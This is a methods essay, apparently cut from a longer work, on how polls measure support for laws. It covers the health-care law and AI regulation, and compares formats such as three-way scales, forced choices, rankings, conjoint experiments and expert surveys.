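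A Fox News poll from April 2010 asked the same 900 voters both kinds of question, which avoids the problem of comparing different samples. Polling Report lists 39% in favor of the law and 54% opposed, but only 22% who thought its changes were about right. So at least 17% of voters favored the law without thinking its changes were about right. Some of them were unsure or thought it was too soon to tell, and most of the others probably wanted the law to go further.

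CNN itself tried a format in March 2010 that can identify such people. It offered four descriptions of the respondent's view:

- 15% approved of the bill becoming law and had no reservations.
- 27% approved but thought it did not go far enough.
- 31% disapproved but supported a few of its proposals.
- 25% disapproved and opposed all of its proposals.

The 27% thought the law was good but insufficient. They outnumbered the people who were fully satisfied with it by almost two to one, but a favor-or-oppose question doesn't distinguish the two groups. The format that does distinguish them has the opposite gap from the follow-up, because it doesn't separate opponents who wanted a stronger law from those who wanted none.

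Readers also have to check which group a percentage refers to. In June 2012, Reuters/Ipsos asked opponents of the law a follow-up question, and 22% said that they favored reform but that the law didn't go far enough, according to Polling Report. Since 44% of adults opposed the law, that is about 10% of all adults. A reader who compared the 22% with CNN's 11% to 17%, which are shares of everyone surveyed, could wrongly conclude that Reuters/Ipsos found this view to be much more common.

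### Polls on the amount of AI regulation

In two surveys in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "too little," "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI.

| Government has done... | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | 65% | 68% |
| About the right amount | 26% | 22% |
| Too much | 8% | 8% |
| Not sure | 1% | 1% |

Annenberg estimates that the share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so opinion may not have changed. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and among these 1,241 people the share rose by 3.4 points, with an interval that barely includes zero.

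The two surveys' published results by party are not directly comparable. Between them, the Annenberg Public Policy Center changed how it sorted people by party, partly by counting those who gave no party as independents. The spring report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), gave the share of independents who said "too little" as 72%, and the summer report gives 61%. The change in definition accounts for this difference, since the spring figure was also 61% under the new definition.

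People who answer "too much" may not always want fewer rules. In the spring survey, Annenberg found that 12% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too much to regulate it, compared with 4% of those who expected a very positive one. People who never used AI were also more than twice as likely to say "too much" as heavy users. Some of them may distrust the government as much as they distrust AI. Others may have taken "done too much" to mean that the government was too involved with the technology. The groups are small, but a few interviews with people who gave this answer could show how they understood it.

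In a pair of surveys published in 2025, Pew Research Center posed a similar question about the future, asking whether people were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not go far enough. Similar shares of the public (58%) and AI experts (56%) were more concerned that it would not go far enough. These answers depend on what people expect the government to do as well as on what they want. Someone who wants a few more rules but expects Congress to pass a ban could reasonably tell Pew they worry that the government will go too far and tell Annenberg that it has done too little so far.

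In early August 2024, AIPI asked 1,000 California voters whether the bill SB 1047 should be weaker. As AIPI describes the answers, 23% thought the bill should be "moderated and made less strict" and agreed that it went too far and might chill innovation. 55% thought it should not be moderated and was good policy as is, and agreed that AI is increasingly powerful and calls for a safety-first approach.

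Both answers combine a verdict on the bill with a reason for it, so a voter who wanted a weaker bill for some other reason had no suitable answer. The release also doesn't report an answer for people who wanted a stricter bill. They would probably have chosen "good policy as is" or said they were not sure, so the 55% may include some of them. Still, the question was a fair test of the amendments that companies were proposing at the time, all of which would have weakened the bill.

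A Gallup poll on the Affordable Care Act shows why pollsters should let respondents say whether they want a law expanded or scaled back. In December 2013, 43% of adults wanted Congress to make minor or major changes to the law. When Gallup asked this group what kind of changes they wanted, 20% of all adults said they wanted to expand the law and 20% said they wanted to scale it back.

### What "too little" leaves open

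A person who says the government has done too little to regulate AI wants more regulation than there is now, but may dislike a given bill. If the status quo is at 0 on the 0-to-10 strictness scale and a testing law is at 4, someone whose ideal point is 1 thinks the government has done too little but would vote against the law, because the status quo is closer to what she wants. Someone who wants a ban would also vote against the law if she thought it would make a ban less likely.

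A campaigner therefore can't cite Annenberg's 65% as support for licensing, a pause or any other specific policy. Opinion on a specific decision can also change while answers to the general question stay about the same. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

"Not far enough" is more informative when the question names a policy, but it still combines people who prefer the policy to nothing with people who don't. In the earlier example of 100 imaginary people polled on mandatory testing, 20 want no new rules and 45 think the testing law is about right. The other 35 would all answer "not far enough", although 25 of them think the law is good but insufficient and 10 think it is counterproductive.

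| Format | If "support" means "better than the status quo" | If "support" means "about what I want" |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose | 70 support, 30 oppose | 45 support, 55 oppose |
| Follow-up to opponents | 20 too far, 10 not far enough | 20 too far, 35 not far enough |
| Three-way scale for everyone | 20 too far, 45 about right, 35 not far enough | Same |

The three-way scale gives the same result however people interpret "support," because it doesn't use the word. This is a good reason to prefer it to the follow-up. But a legislator can't tell from the scale whether the testing law would win a vote, since of the 35 who say "not far enough," 25 would vote for the law and 10 would vote against it.

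### Two questions instead of one

Asking everyone two questions solves this problem:

1. Would adopting this policy be better or worse than leaving things as they are?
2. Would you prefer something stricter, something looser, or this policy as proposed?

The answers form a grid, shown here with the same 100 people:

| | Prefers stricter | Prefers it as proposed | Prefers looser |
|---|---|---|---|
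| **Better than the status quo** | Insufficient but good (25) | About right (45) | Too strict, but better than nothing (0) |
| **Worse than the status quo** | Counterproductive (10) | Contradictory (0) | No new rules (20) |

The top row adds up to 70, the number of people who would vote for the law over the status quo. The columns show how respondents would amend the law, and their totals match those from the three-way scale.

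The grid also covers people who think a law goes too far but would rather have it than nothing. Many people probably held this view in the health-care debate. When Pew asked opponents of the law in November 2014 what Republican leaders should do, they split almost evenly, with 24% of all adults wanting to get rid of the law and 25% wanting to modify it. In CNN's poll that July, only 17% had opposed the law because it wasn't liberal enough, so some of the people who wanted to modify it probably thought it was too liberal. A poll on AI that treated "too far" as a vote against the bill would wrongly count such people as opponents.

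The "no new rules" cell can also include people who would accept a weaker law, such as someone with an ideal point of 1. To separate these people from those who want no law, a pollster can offer "no law at all" as its own answer to the second question.

Hardly anyone can sincerely think a policy is worse than the status quo and also prefer it as proposed, so the pollster can use the share of respondents in this cell to estimate careless answering. Suppose one respondent in ten clicks at random, which puts about 1.7% of the sample in each of the six cells. If 2% of careful respondents think the policy is counterproductive, 3.5% of the sample will fall in the cell for that view, which overstates the group by three-quarters. But 1.7% will fall in the contradictory cell, and subtracting this leaves 1.8%, close to the true figure. The correction works less well if careless respondents favor certain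 answers, such as the first on the list, so the pollster should randomize the order of the options.

Question order could also affect the answers. Respondents who have just thought about a stricter policy may judge the proposal more harshly, so half the sample should get the questions in reverse order.

Some people's views don't fit on a single scale of strictness. In a USA Today/Gallup poll in March 2010, 65% said the health-care law expanded the government's role too much, and 51% said it did not go far enough in regulating the health-care industry. At least 16% must have agreed with both. Someone could likewise want an AI bill to have tougher tests but cover fewer companies. The second question should therefore include the answer "stricter in some ways and less strict in others."

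### Wordings for a licensing law and a scaling policy

A question about a licensing law could read:

> Companies do not currently need a federal license to train AI systems. A proposed law would require a license to train any system that costs more than $100 million to train. A federal agency could refuse the license if the company had not shown that it could prevent the system from causing a disaster.
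>
> 1. Compared with leaving the rules as they are now, would adopting this law be better, worse or about the same?
>
> 2. If you could change the proposed law, what would you do? Make it stricter; make it less strict; make it stricter in some ways and less strict in others; keep it as proposed; have no such law.

Both questions also need a "not sure" option. The first sentence matters because many respondents won't know the present rules, and someone who thinks companies already need a license may see the law as pointless. Because AI law changes quickly, the pollster has to check shortly before the survey that the sentence is still true.

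For a company's scaling policy, the status quo is different. The alternative to the policy may be that the company makes no commitment, and "stricter" could mean either a tougher promise or a law:

> An AI company is considering a policy for its own systems. It would test each new system for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If its safeguards were too weak for the abilities it found, it would stop training more powerful systems until the safeguards improved. No law would require the company to keep this promise, and it could change the policy later.
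>
> 1. Would adopting this policy be better, worse or about the same compared with the company having no such policy?
>
> 2. Would you prefer the company's commitments to be stricter, less strict or the same?
>
> 3. Should the government require companies to have a policy like this, require something stricter, or leave it to the companies?

In the 2023 dispute over these policies, Holden Karnofsky would presumably have answered "better" to the first question and asked for something stricter in the third. Simeon Campos, one of the critics, would probably have answered "worse" to the first but also asked for something stricter in the third.

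Researchers should also ask people who answer "worse" and want something stricter why they chose that answer. Some may fear that the policy would make the company look safer than it is, and the company could partly reassure them by publishing its test results. Others may fear losing the chance of a law, and to satisfy them the company would have to do something else, such as publicly support one.

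## Making respondents choose between policies

In a *forced-choice* question, a pollster presents two policies and asks which one the respondent prefers, so the respondent doesn't have to guess what to compare a policy with. The result depends heavily on which alternative the pollster picks, and it doesn't show how many respondents dislike both policies.

### One ban, with 63% or 21% support

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters which approach to AI regulation they would prefer. It asked three times, with a different pair of policies each time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the wording of the three policies:

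- *No regulation*: AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models."
- *Regulatory guardrails*: companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control."
- *Ban*: building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal "for the time being," until more research had proved such systems safe.

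| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation but 21% when it was guardrails, though the wording of the ban barely changed. Campaigners for a ban and their opponents could both quote this poll accurately to support their positions.

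The 63% is close to the 64% who supported a pause until proof of safety when the Future of Life Institute asked about each policy separately in 2025. This may be a coincidence, because the two surveys had different samples and wordings. But we would expect similar figures if people who rate a pause on its own compare it with having few rules.

In its summary chart, the AI Policy Institute calls the strictest option "an outright ban," but the question describes a pause. Voters might have chosen the pause more often than they would have chosen a ban.

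The wording also favors guardrails. Their description names two frightening dangers they would address, while the description of the ban names none. Neither description mentions any drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute wrote that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached," but these three questions contain no arguments against it. The results therefore can't show how much support guardrails would get if respondents were first warned about China or slower innovation. A separate question about a bill to require safety tests did include objections, and 71% supported the bill.

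### Who answered, and what they had already read

The crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute (2026), which break the answers down by group, show 1,007 respondents for each of the three choices, so everyone answered all three. AIPI describes some of its questions as split-sample experiments, but the toplines mark only two of the 35 questions as restricted to part of the sample, both about past votes and party leanings.

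AIPI also reports that support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight "framings." These framings describe different policies with different alternatives, and the same people answered them, so the 19-point range is not an estimate of the effect of wording.

Before reaching the three choices, respondents had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and had considered a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful. These earlier questions may have made the option of no regulation less appealing.

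The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. AIPI's margin of error of ±4.2 points implies that the sample carried about as much information as a simple random sample of 540, and even this assumes that panel members resemble other voters. In 2023, AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and got similar results. The similarity is evidence that AIPI's panels are reasonable, but a biased question would have skewed both polls in the same way.

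AIPI, which advocates for regulation, designed and ran this survey itself. This is a reason for particular caution about the finding that guardrails, a policy close to AIPI's own position, beat both alternatives. A fairer description could have changed the margins, but they are large enough that it probably would not have reversed either result.

### What the percentages prove

The published percentages limit how many people can hold each combination of views. For example, 63% chose the ban over no regulation and only 21% chose it over guardrails, so at least 42% chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. As with the Future of Life Institute's list, the smallest possible overlap between two answers is the sum of their shares minus 100%, and the largest is the smaller of the two shares.

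| Answers | Least possible share | Greatest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Ban over no regulation, but not ban over guardrails | 42% | 63% |
| Guardrails over both alternatives | 44% | 66% |
| Ban over guardrails, guardrails over no regulation | 0% | 21% |
| Ban over guardrails, no regulation over guardrails | 0% | 8% |

Most respondents who chose the ban over no regulation therefore did not prefer it to guardrails. AIPI interprets their answers more as opposition to having no regulation than as a call for a ban, and the numbers support this.

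People who chose the ban over guardrails, and guardrails over no regulation, think guardrails are good but insufficient. They could make up between 0% and 21% of the voters sampled, though a share of zero would require a strange pattern of answers. Of the 21% who chose the ban over guardrails, at most 8 points can have chosen no regulation over guardrails. If the share were zero, the other 13 points or more must have come from the 14% who were not sure whether guardrails were better than no regulation, so nearly all of that group must have preferred the ban to guardrails. More likely, many of them were also unsure whether the ban was better than guardrails. If all of them were, at least 13% of voters thought guardrails were good but insufficient.

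The results by party narrow the range slightly without any such assumption. Among Democrats, 26% chose the ban over guardrails and 82% chose guardrails over no regulation, so at least 8% must have made both choices. Democrats were 35% of the sample, so this group is at least about 3% of all voters.

AIPI could replace these ranges with exact figures by publishing a cross-tabulation of the three answers. The existing crosstabs compare men with women and Republicans with Democrats, but not one policy answer with another. AIPI wouldn't need to collect new data, because the same people answered all three questions.

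Making respondents choose between policies would also expose careless answers. Someone who prefers guardrails to no regulation and a ban to guardrails should prefer a ban to no regulation. Choosing between each pair of these three policies can produce eight patterns of answers, two of which are circular. A person who picks at random therefore gives a circular pattern a quarter of the time. If 2% of respondents gave circular patterns, about 8% were probably answering at random, assuming that careful respondents never contradict themselves.

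### Why "no regulation" is not the status quo

AIPI told respondents in its survey that federal experts were working with major AI companies to test advanced models before release. "No regulation" might mean keeping this arrangement and adding nothing, or abolishing every existing rule. The option's description supports both interpretations, because it rules out "additional regulation" of producers but also places all responsibility on users.

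The 78% who preferred guardrails to no regulation may include people who want light regulation and would rather keep the present rules. Suppose that no regulation is at 0 on the strictness scale, the present rules are at 2 and guardrails are at 4. A voter with an ideal point of 2.5 prefers guardrails to no regulation but prefers the present rules to guardrails, so she is part of the 78% but would vote against a guardrails bill. The same is true of everyone with an ideal point between 2 and 3, so 78% may overstate how many people want guardrails adopted.

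The greatest possible share of people who find guardrails counterproductive also depends on whether the alternative is the present rules or no regulation. Someone who wants a ban may prefer the present rules to guardrails, for fear that guardrails would give false comfort, but still prefer guardrails to abolishing all rules. AIPI's questions would classify her as thinking guardrails good but insufficient. At most 8% can prefer both a ban and no regulation to guardrails, but up to 21% could prefer both a ban and the present rules to guardrails. A pollster can avoid this problem by describing the present rules and offering them as the alternative.

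### Agreeing with a statement and choosing a policy

In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that AI companies should hold off on building smarter-than-human systems until they can show they can control them, but only 21% chose the ban over guardrails. So at least 61% agreed with the statement without choosing the ban.

These voters' answers could be consistent. The ban covers any system more powerful than today's, including many that would be less capable than humans at most tasks. The guardrails also require companies to prevent AI from evading human control, so a voter could see them as a way to meet the condition in the statement. The statement describes what companies should do, while the ban would make building the systems it covers unlawful and possibly criminal.

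The questions also differ in format. Voters could agree with the statement without giving up anything, but choosing the ban meant giving up guardrails. Acquiescence probably added a few points to the 82% as well. A legislator who wants to know which bill voters prefer should therefore rely on the choice question. The 82% does show that few voters oppose the principle.

Polls on international cooperation show a similar difference. In May 2026, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. A month later, AIPI gave voters arguments for and against working with other countries on shared safety standards, then found 55% in favor and 26% opposed. Voters can support shared standards and still prefer independence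 when they have to choose, although the two polls also described cooperation differently.

### When respondents dislike both options

AIPI also asked about data centers in voters' own communities, again with three pairs. When the choice was between keeping new data centers out and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep them out and 21% to allow them. When the second option was to allow them with AI guardrails, 38% chose to keep them out and 47% to allow them. Voters preferred data centers with guardrails to those with no AI-specific rules by 73% to 6%.

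The 19-point drop in support for keeping data centers out could occur without anyone changing their mind. A voter who ranks guardrails first, prohibition second and unregulated data centers last will choose the prohibition over unregulated data centers, but guardrails over the prohibition. At least 11% of voters ($38 + 73 - 100$) chose guardrails over no rules but preferred having no data center to having one with guardrails.

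The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) states that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" a local data center with guardrails. These percentages come from a choice between a data center with guardrails and one with no rules, and respondents could not refuse both. When Democrats could choose between a data center with guardrails and no data center, they split evenly, 44% to 44%. AIPI therefore counted at least 28% of Democrats as accepting a data center with guardrails even though they did not choose one when they could refuse it.

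Forcing respondents to choose can hide a large group who would reject every option. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between pairs of programs for improving their diet and exercise. Each patient answered nine questions that required a choice and nine that also offered "none." When "none" was available, an average of 54% of patients chose a program, and about a fifth refused every program.

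Some of these patients may have wanted to avoid a difficult comparison. Less educated patients chose "none" more often, as did those who saw this option in the first half of the questionnaire. Veldwijk and colleagues therefore suggested a *dual response*, in which people first choose between the two programs and then decide whether they would take part. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used this design for the same reason, making respondents compare the options before they could reject both.

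After respondents choose between two AI policies, a poll could ask, "Would you rather adopt the policy you just chose, or keep the present rules?" The pollster should describe the present rules rather than just offer "none" as an option, because a voter who rejects both policies still has to live under some rules.

### Rankings and best–worst choices

Instead of asking about three pairs, a pollster can ask respondents to rank the present rules, a testing law and a ban from best to worst. There are six possible rankings, and they match the four positions on the testing law:

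| Ranking | Position on the testing law |
|---|---|
| Present rules first (two rankings) | No new rules |
| Testing law first (two rankings) | About right |
| Ban, testing law, present rules | Insufficient but good |
| Ban, present rules, testing law | Counterproductive |

A ranking saves more time as the number of policies grows. Comparing $k$ policies in pairs takes $k(k-1)/2$ questions, which is 3 for three policies and 10 for five. A ranking replaces these with one question, but sorting five long descriptions is hard, and a ranking can't reveal circular answers.

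Rankings also force people to express preferences they may not have. Suppose 35 people in a sample of 100 want a ban, and 20 of those 35 don't care which of the two weaker policies they get otherwise. If those 20 order the two at random, about 10 will look like people who find the testing law counterproductive. Letting respondents give policies the same rank solves this problem.

The ban can also be too extreme an alternative to identify voters who want a somewhat stricter law. If the testing law is at 4 on the strictness scale and the ban is at 10, a voter with an ideal point of 6 ranks the law first, although she finds it too weak. The two-question design, which asks whether a policy is better than the status quo and then whether it should be stricter, classifies her correctly. To do the same with a ranking, the pollster would need to add a policy between the law and the ban.

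In a *best–worst* question, respondents pick only the best and worst policies on a list. For three policies, this gives the full ranking. For $k$ policies, it gives $2k-3$ of the pairwise preferences, which is 5 out of 6 for a list of four, but the missing one can be the most important. If the list consists of no regulation, the present rules, a testing law and a ban, many people who want a ban will pick it as the best and no regulation as the worst. Their answers don't show whether they prefer the testing law to the present rules, so the pollster can't tell whether they think the law would be good but insufficient, or counterproductive. Dropping "no regulation" from the list fixes this.

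### Comparing packages of features

Real bills combine many features, and voters may like some and dislike others. In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between packages whose features a computer combines at random. Because the combinations are random, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a package. The method works like the eight-version experiment for SB 1047, except that each respondent judges many versions.

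Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in three ways:

- Their purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop them.
- They would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

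These features make eight possible packages. Each respondent saw nine pairs of packages, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For every pair, respondents chose one package and rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

Safety had the largest effect. Respondents chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation (about 56% of the time versus 44%). The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. In the United States, respondents favored safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the near tie in the Fox News poll.

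The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two were paired, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When both were for safety, respondents had to choose one and reject the other, so safety proposals were chosen exactly half the time. If $x$ is how often respondents chose safety over innovation, then $0.43 \times 0.5 + 0.57x = 0.56$, so $x$ is about 60%.

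Respondents also chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, an 11.6-point advantage over the one listed second and nearly as large as the effect of safety. This didn't bias the estimates, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it could bias a poll that lists its options in a fixed order. In AIPI's toplines, the winning policy was listed second in all three choices about AI regulation and all three about data centers, so a similar bias toward the first option would have made the winning policies' leads look smaller than they were.

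Earlier choices can also influence later ones. The preference for government over firms was 4 points stronger in the second three pairs than in the first three, a change about as large as the average preference. Respondents may have become clearer about their views as they went along, or adopted a simple rule to get through the remaining pairs.

The ratings help show whether people disliked both proposals in a pair. Even proposals with the less popular features received average ratings above 4, the midpoint. This doesn't prove that most people supported them, because a few ratings of 7 can outweigh many of 3. Lundgren and Tallberg also didn't offer the current rules as an option, and none of the features describes how strict a proposal is. Their experiment therefore can't show how many people think a given law is good but insufficient.

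Miller and Ziegler (2024), in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, repeated two earlier experiments and found that leaving out a realistic option to reject both policy packages could change the estimated effects. In theory, an effect can even reverse direction if the people who care most about a feature would abstain whenever neither package has it.

### An average effect is not majority support

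Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an average effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. A 12-point effect in favor of safety therefore does not establish that most people prefer safety to innovation.

This example adapts one about election candidates from Imai (2020), in *Discussion*. Five voters compare four policy packages, each of which favors either safety or innovation and puts either the government or firms in charge. Three voters care most about having the government in charge and mildly prefer innovation. The other two care most about safety and mildly prefer having the government in charge.

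| Preference | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| First | Government, innovation | Government, safety |
| Second | Government, safety | Firms, safety |
| Third | Firms, innovation | Government, innovation |
| Fourth | Firms, safety | Firms, innovation |

When two packages differ only in their purpose, innovation wins by three votes to two. But now let every package compete with the other three, so that each can win up to 15 votes:

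| Package | Votes won |
|---|---|
| Government, safety | 12 |
| Government, innovation | 11 |
| Firms, safety | 4 |
| Firms, innovation | 3 |

The safety packages win 16 of the 30 votes and the innovation packages win 14. The average effect of safety is therefore $16/30 - 14/30$, or about +7 points, even though most voters prefer innovation. The two voters who prefer safety choose the safety package whenever it is paired with an innovation package. The other three always choose the innovation package only when the same body would be in charge of both. The average gives more weight to people with strong preferences about a feature, because the feature decides more of their choices.

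Imai, a statistician at Harvard, notes that critics and defenders of the method agree on this arithmetic. They disagree about whether the average is useful. It measures how many votes a package would gain, on average, if one of its features changed. This suits a drafter still deciding on every part of a bill, but a legislator considering one amendment to an otherwise finished bill wants to know how many people prefer the amended version.

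The average can also depend on which packages people compare, so Imai advises against making all combinations equally common without a good reason. Lundgren and Tallberg made them equally common, including the unusual combination of technology firms writing international safety rules. But they found no significant interactions when they tested the features in pairs, so a different mix of combinations would probably have given similar averages.

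Their data could also show more directly whether most people prefer safety when everything else is equal. About one pair in seven, or some 18,000 pairs, probably differed only in purpose, and the share of people who chose safety could be calculated from those pairs alone.

### Which formats separate the four positions

The table below shows how people with each of the four positions on a testing law would answer in each format. A format does not distinguish between positions that have the same answer in its row. "Either" means the answer depends on whether the respondent compares the law with the status quo or with what she wants. For the conditional questions, the policy is a ban that lasts until AI is proven safe.

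The times are rough planning estimates, based on 20 seconds to read about each policy (including the present rules if the question describes them), 10 seconds for each answer, 20 seconds to rank three policies, 30 seconds to type a reason and 30 seconds for each pair in a conjoint experiment. On these assumptions, the pair of questions about better or worse and stricter or looser is the quickest closed format that separates all four positions. An open-ended "Why?" takes respondents about as long, but someone has to sort the replies, and many people won't explain enough to show their position.

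| Format | No new rules | About right | Insufficient but good | Counterproductive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support/oppose or agree/disagree | No | Yes | Either | No | 30 sec. |
| Law and ban rated separately | No to both | Yes to law | Either on law, yes to ban | No to law, yes to ban | 60 sec. |
| "Require" tests, then "allow" release | No, yes | Yes, yes | Either, no | No, no | 40 sec. |
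| One conditional question | No | Yes | Either | No | 30 sec. |
| Three conditional questions | Allow now and later | Prohibit now, allow later | Prohibit now and later | Prohibit now and later | 50 sec. |
| Threshold, random levels (group shares only) | Above the law's level | At the law's level | Below the law's level | Below the law's level | 30 sec. |
| Ladder of four policies | Lowest step | The law's step | Higher step | Higher step | 90 sec. |
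| Follow-up to opponents | Too far | Not asked | Not asked, or not far enough | Not far enough | 30–40 sec. |
| Three-way scale for everyone | Too far | About right | Not far enough | Not far enough | 30 sec. |
| Better or worse, then stricter or looser | Worse, looser | Better, as proposed | Better, stricter | Worse, stricter | 60 sec. |
| Support/oppose, then "Why?" | Too strict | Satisfied | Weak but helpful | Weak and harmful | 60 sec., plus sorting |
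| Choice between law and present rules | Present rules | Law | Law | Present rules | 50 sec. |
| Choice between law and ban | Usually law | Law | Ban | Ban | 50 sec. |
| All three pairs | Present rules beat both | Law beats both | Ban beats law, law beats present rules | Ban beats present rules, present rules beat law | 90 sec. |
| Ranking or best–worst, three policies | Present rules first | Law first | Ban first, present rules last | Ban first, law last | 80 sec. |
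| Conjoint, nine pairs | Average effects only | Average effects only | Average effects only | Average effects only | 4.5 min. |

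## Surveying experts

AI experts need less explanation than the public does, since most have heard of licensing and scaling policies and some have argued about them in print. But they also know how legislators and journalists are likely to use the results, and some work for companies that the policies would apply to or for groups that campaign for them.

### Who counts as an expert

A pollster can check a sample of American adults against the census, but nobody keeps a full list of AI experts, so each research team has to make its own. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) emailed its survey to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) sampled people at universities, nonprofits and "AGI labs," its term for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that aim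 to build artificial general intelligence. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) invited 268 members of an AI policy network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, and 111 AI researchers outside the network.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Practices at AGI labs | April–May 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% |
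| Thresholds | September–October 2024 | 379 | 166 | 44% |

The smallest survey provides the most information about the people it invited. Of its 51 respondents, 50 agreed that AGI labs should commission outside audits of their models. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply disagreed, 54% of those invited would still agree.

This kind of argument does not work with a 15% response rate. Among the AI authors who responded, 35% said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, depending on what the other 85% thought.

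Even a modest difference in willingness to reply is enough to make survey results misleading. Suppose 30% of researchers want slower progress, and 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 13% of everyone else. The response rate is then about 15%, and 40% of respondents want slower progress. The usual margin of error for 2,778 respondents is under 2 points and would not reflect this 10-point error.

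Grace and colleagues described the subject only vaguely in their invitation, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. They also offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that the payment raised the response rate. They looked for signs of response bias and found none that would affect the results much.

A high response rate doesn't correct for a skewed invitation list. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favored experts they already knew when choosing the 92 people to invite. Most of those invited had a record of work on AGI safety and governance, so researchers who think the subject is overblown were unlikely to be included.

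### Wording effects among AI researchers

A 2023 survey of AI researchers is still one of the best tests of how wording affects experts' answers, though its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of two versions of the question. In the *fixed-years* version, respondents estimated how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, they estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

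A consistent person should give the same forecast whether the question fixes the years and asks for probabilities or fixes the probabilities and asks for years. But the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the fixed-years version and 17 years away in the other. Earlier surveys in the same series found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

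Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that they could fully automate every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the second date should not be later than the first.

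The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when automation would be feasible. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

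Experts' answers about extinction also conflicted. One group of 1,321 authors gave an average probability of 16.2% and a median of 5% that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A separate group of 661 gave an average of 19.4% and a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. The 3.2-point difference between the averages is more than chance would explain. Naming a specific danger seems to have made the outcome look more likely, and could raise experts' support for a policy in the same way.

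Adding research on bias to the survey's examples of AI safety research made no detectable difference to how much respondents thought society should prioritize the field. Experts can also answer carelessly. Of the 2,778 respondents, 196 at least once gave a milestone a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both kinds of forecasting question to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would be able to perceive and feel (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question ($p = 0.88$), or between researchers and the public.

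This is weaker evidence against a wording effect than it seems. When the question gave probabilities and asked for dates, researchers' median date for a 50% chance that AI will have feelings was 2050. When it gave dates and asked for probabilities, their median answers were 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2071. The comparison is rough, but the gap is in the same direction as in the survey of AI authors. Respondents asked for dates also could not answer "never," although researchers on average put the chance of "never" at 29%. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that AI will never have feelings has no date for a 50% chance, but had to give one.

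### Agreeing with 50 safeguards

Expert surveys on policy often ask how far people agree with a list of statements. In the 2023 survey on AGI labs, Schuett and colleagues listed 50 practices, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and respondents rated each from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that labs should follow a given practice and 4.6% disagreed. Even the least popular practice, notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model, had an average rating above zero.

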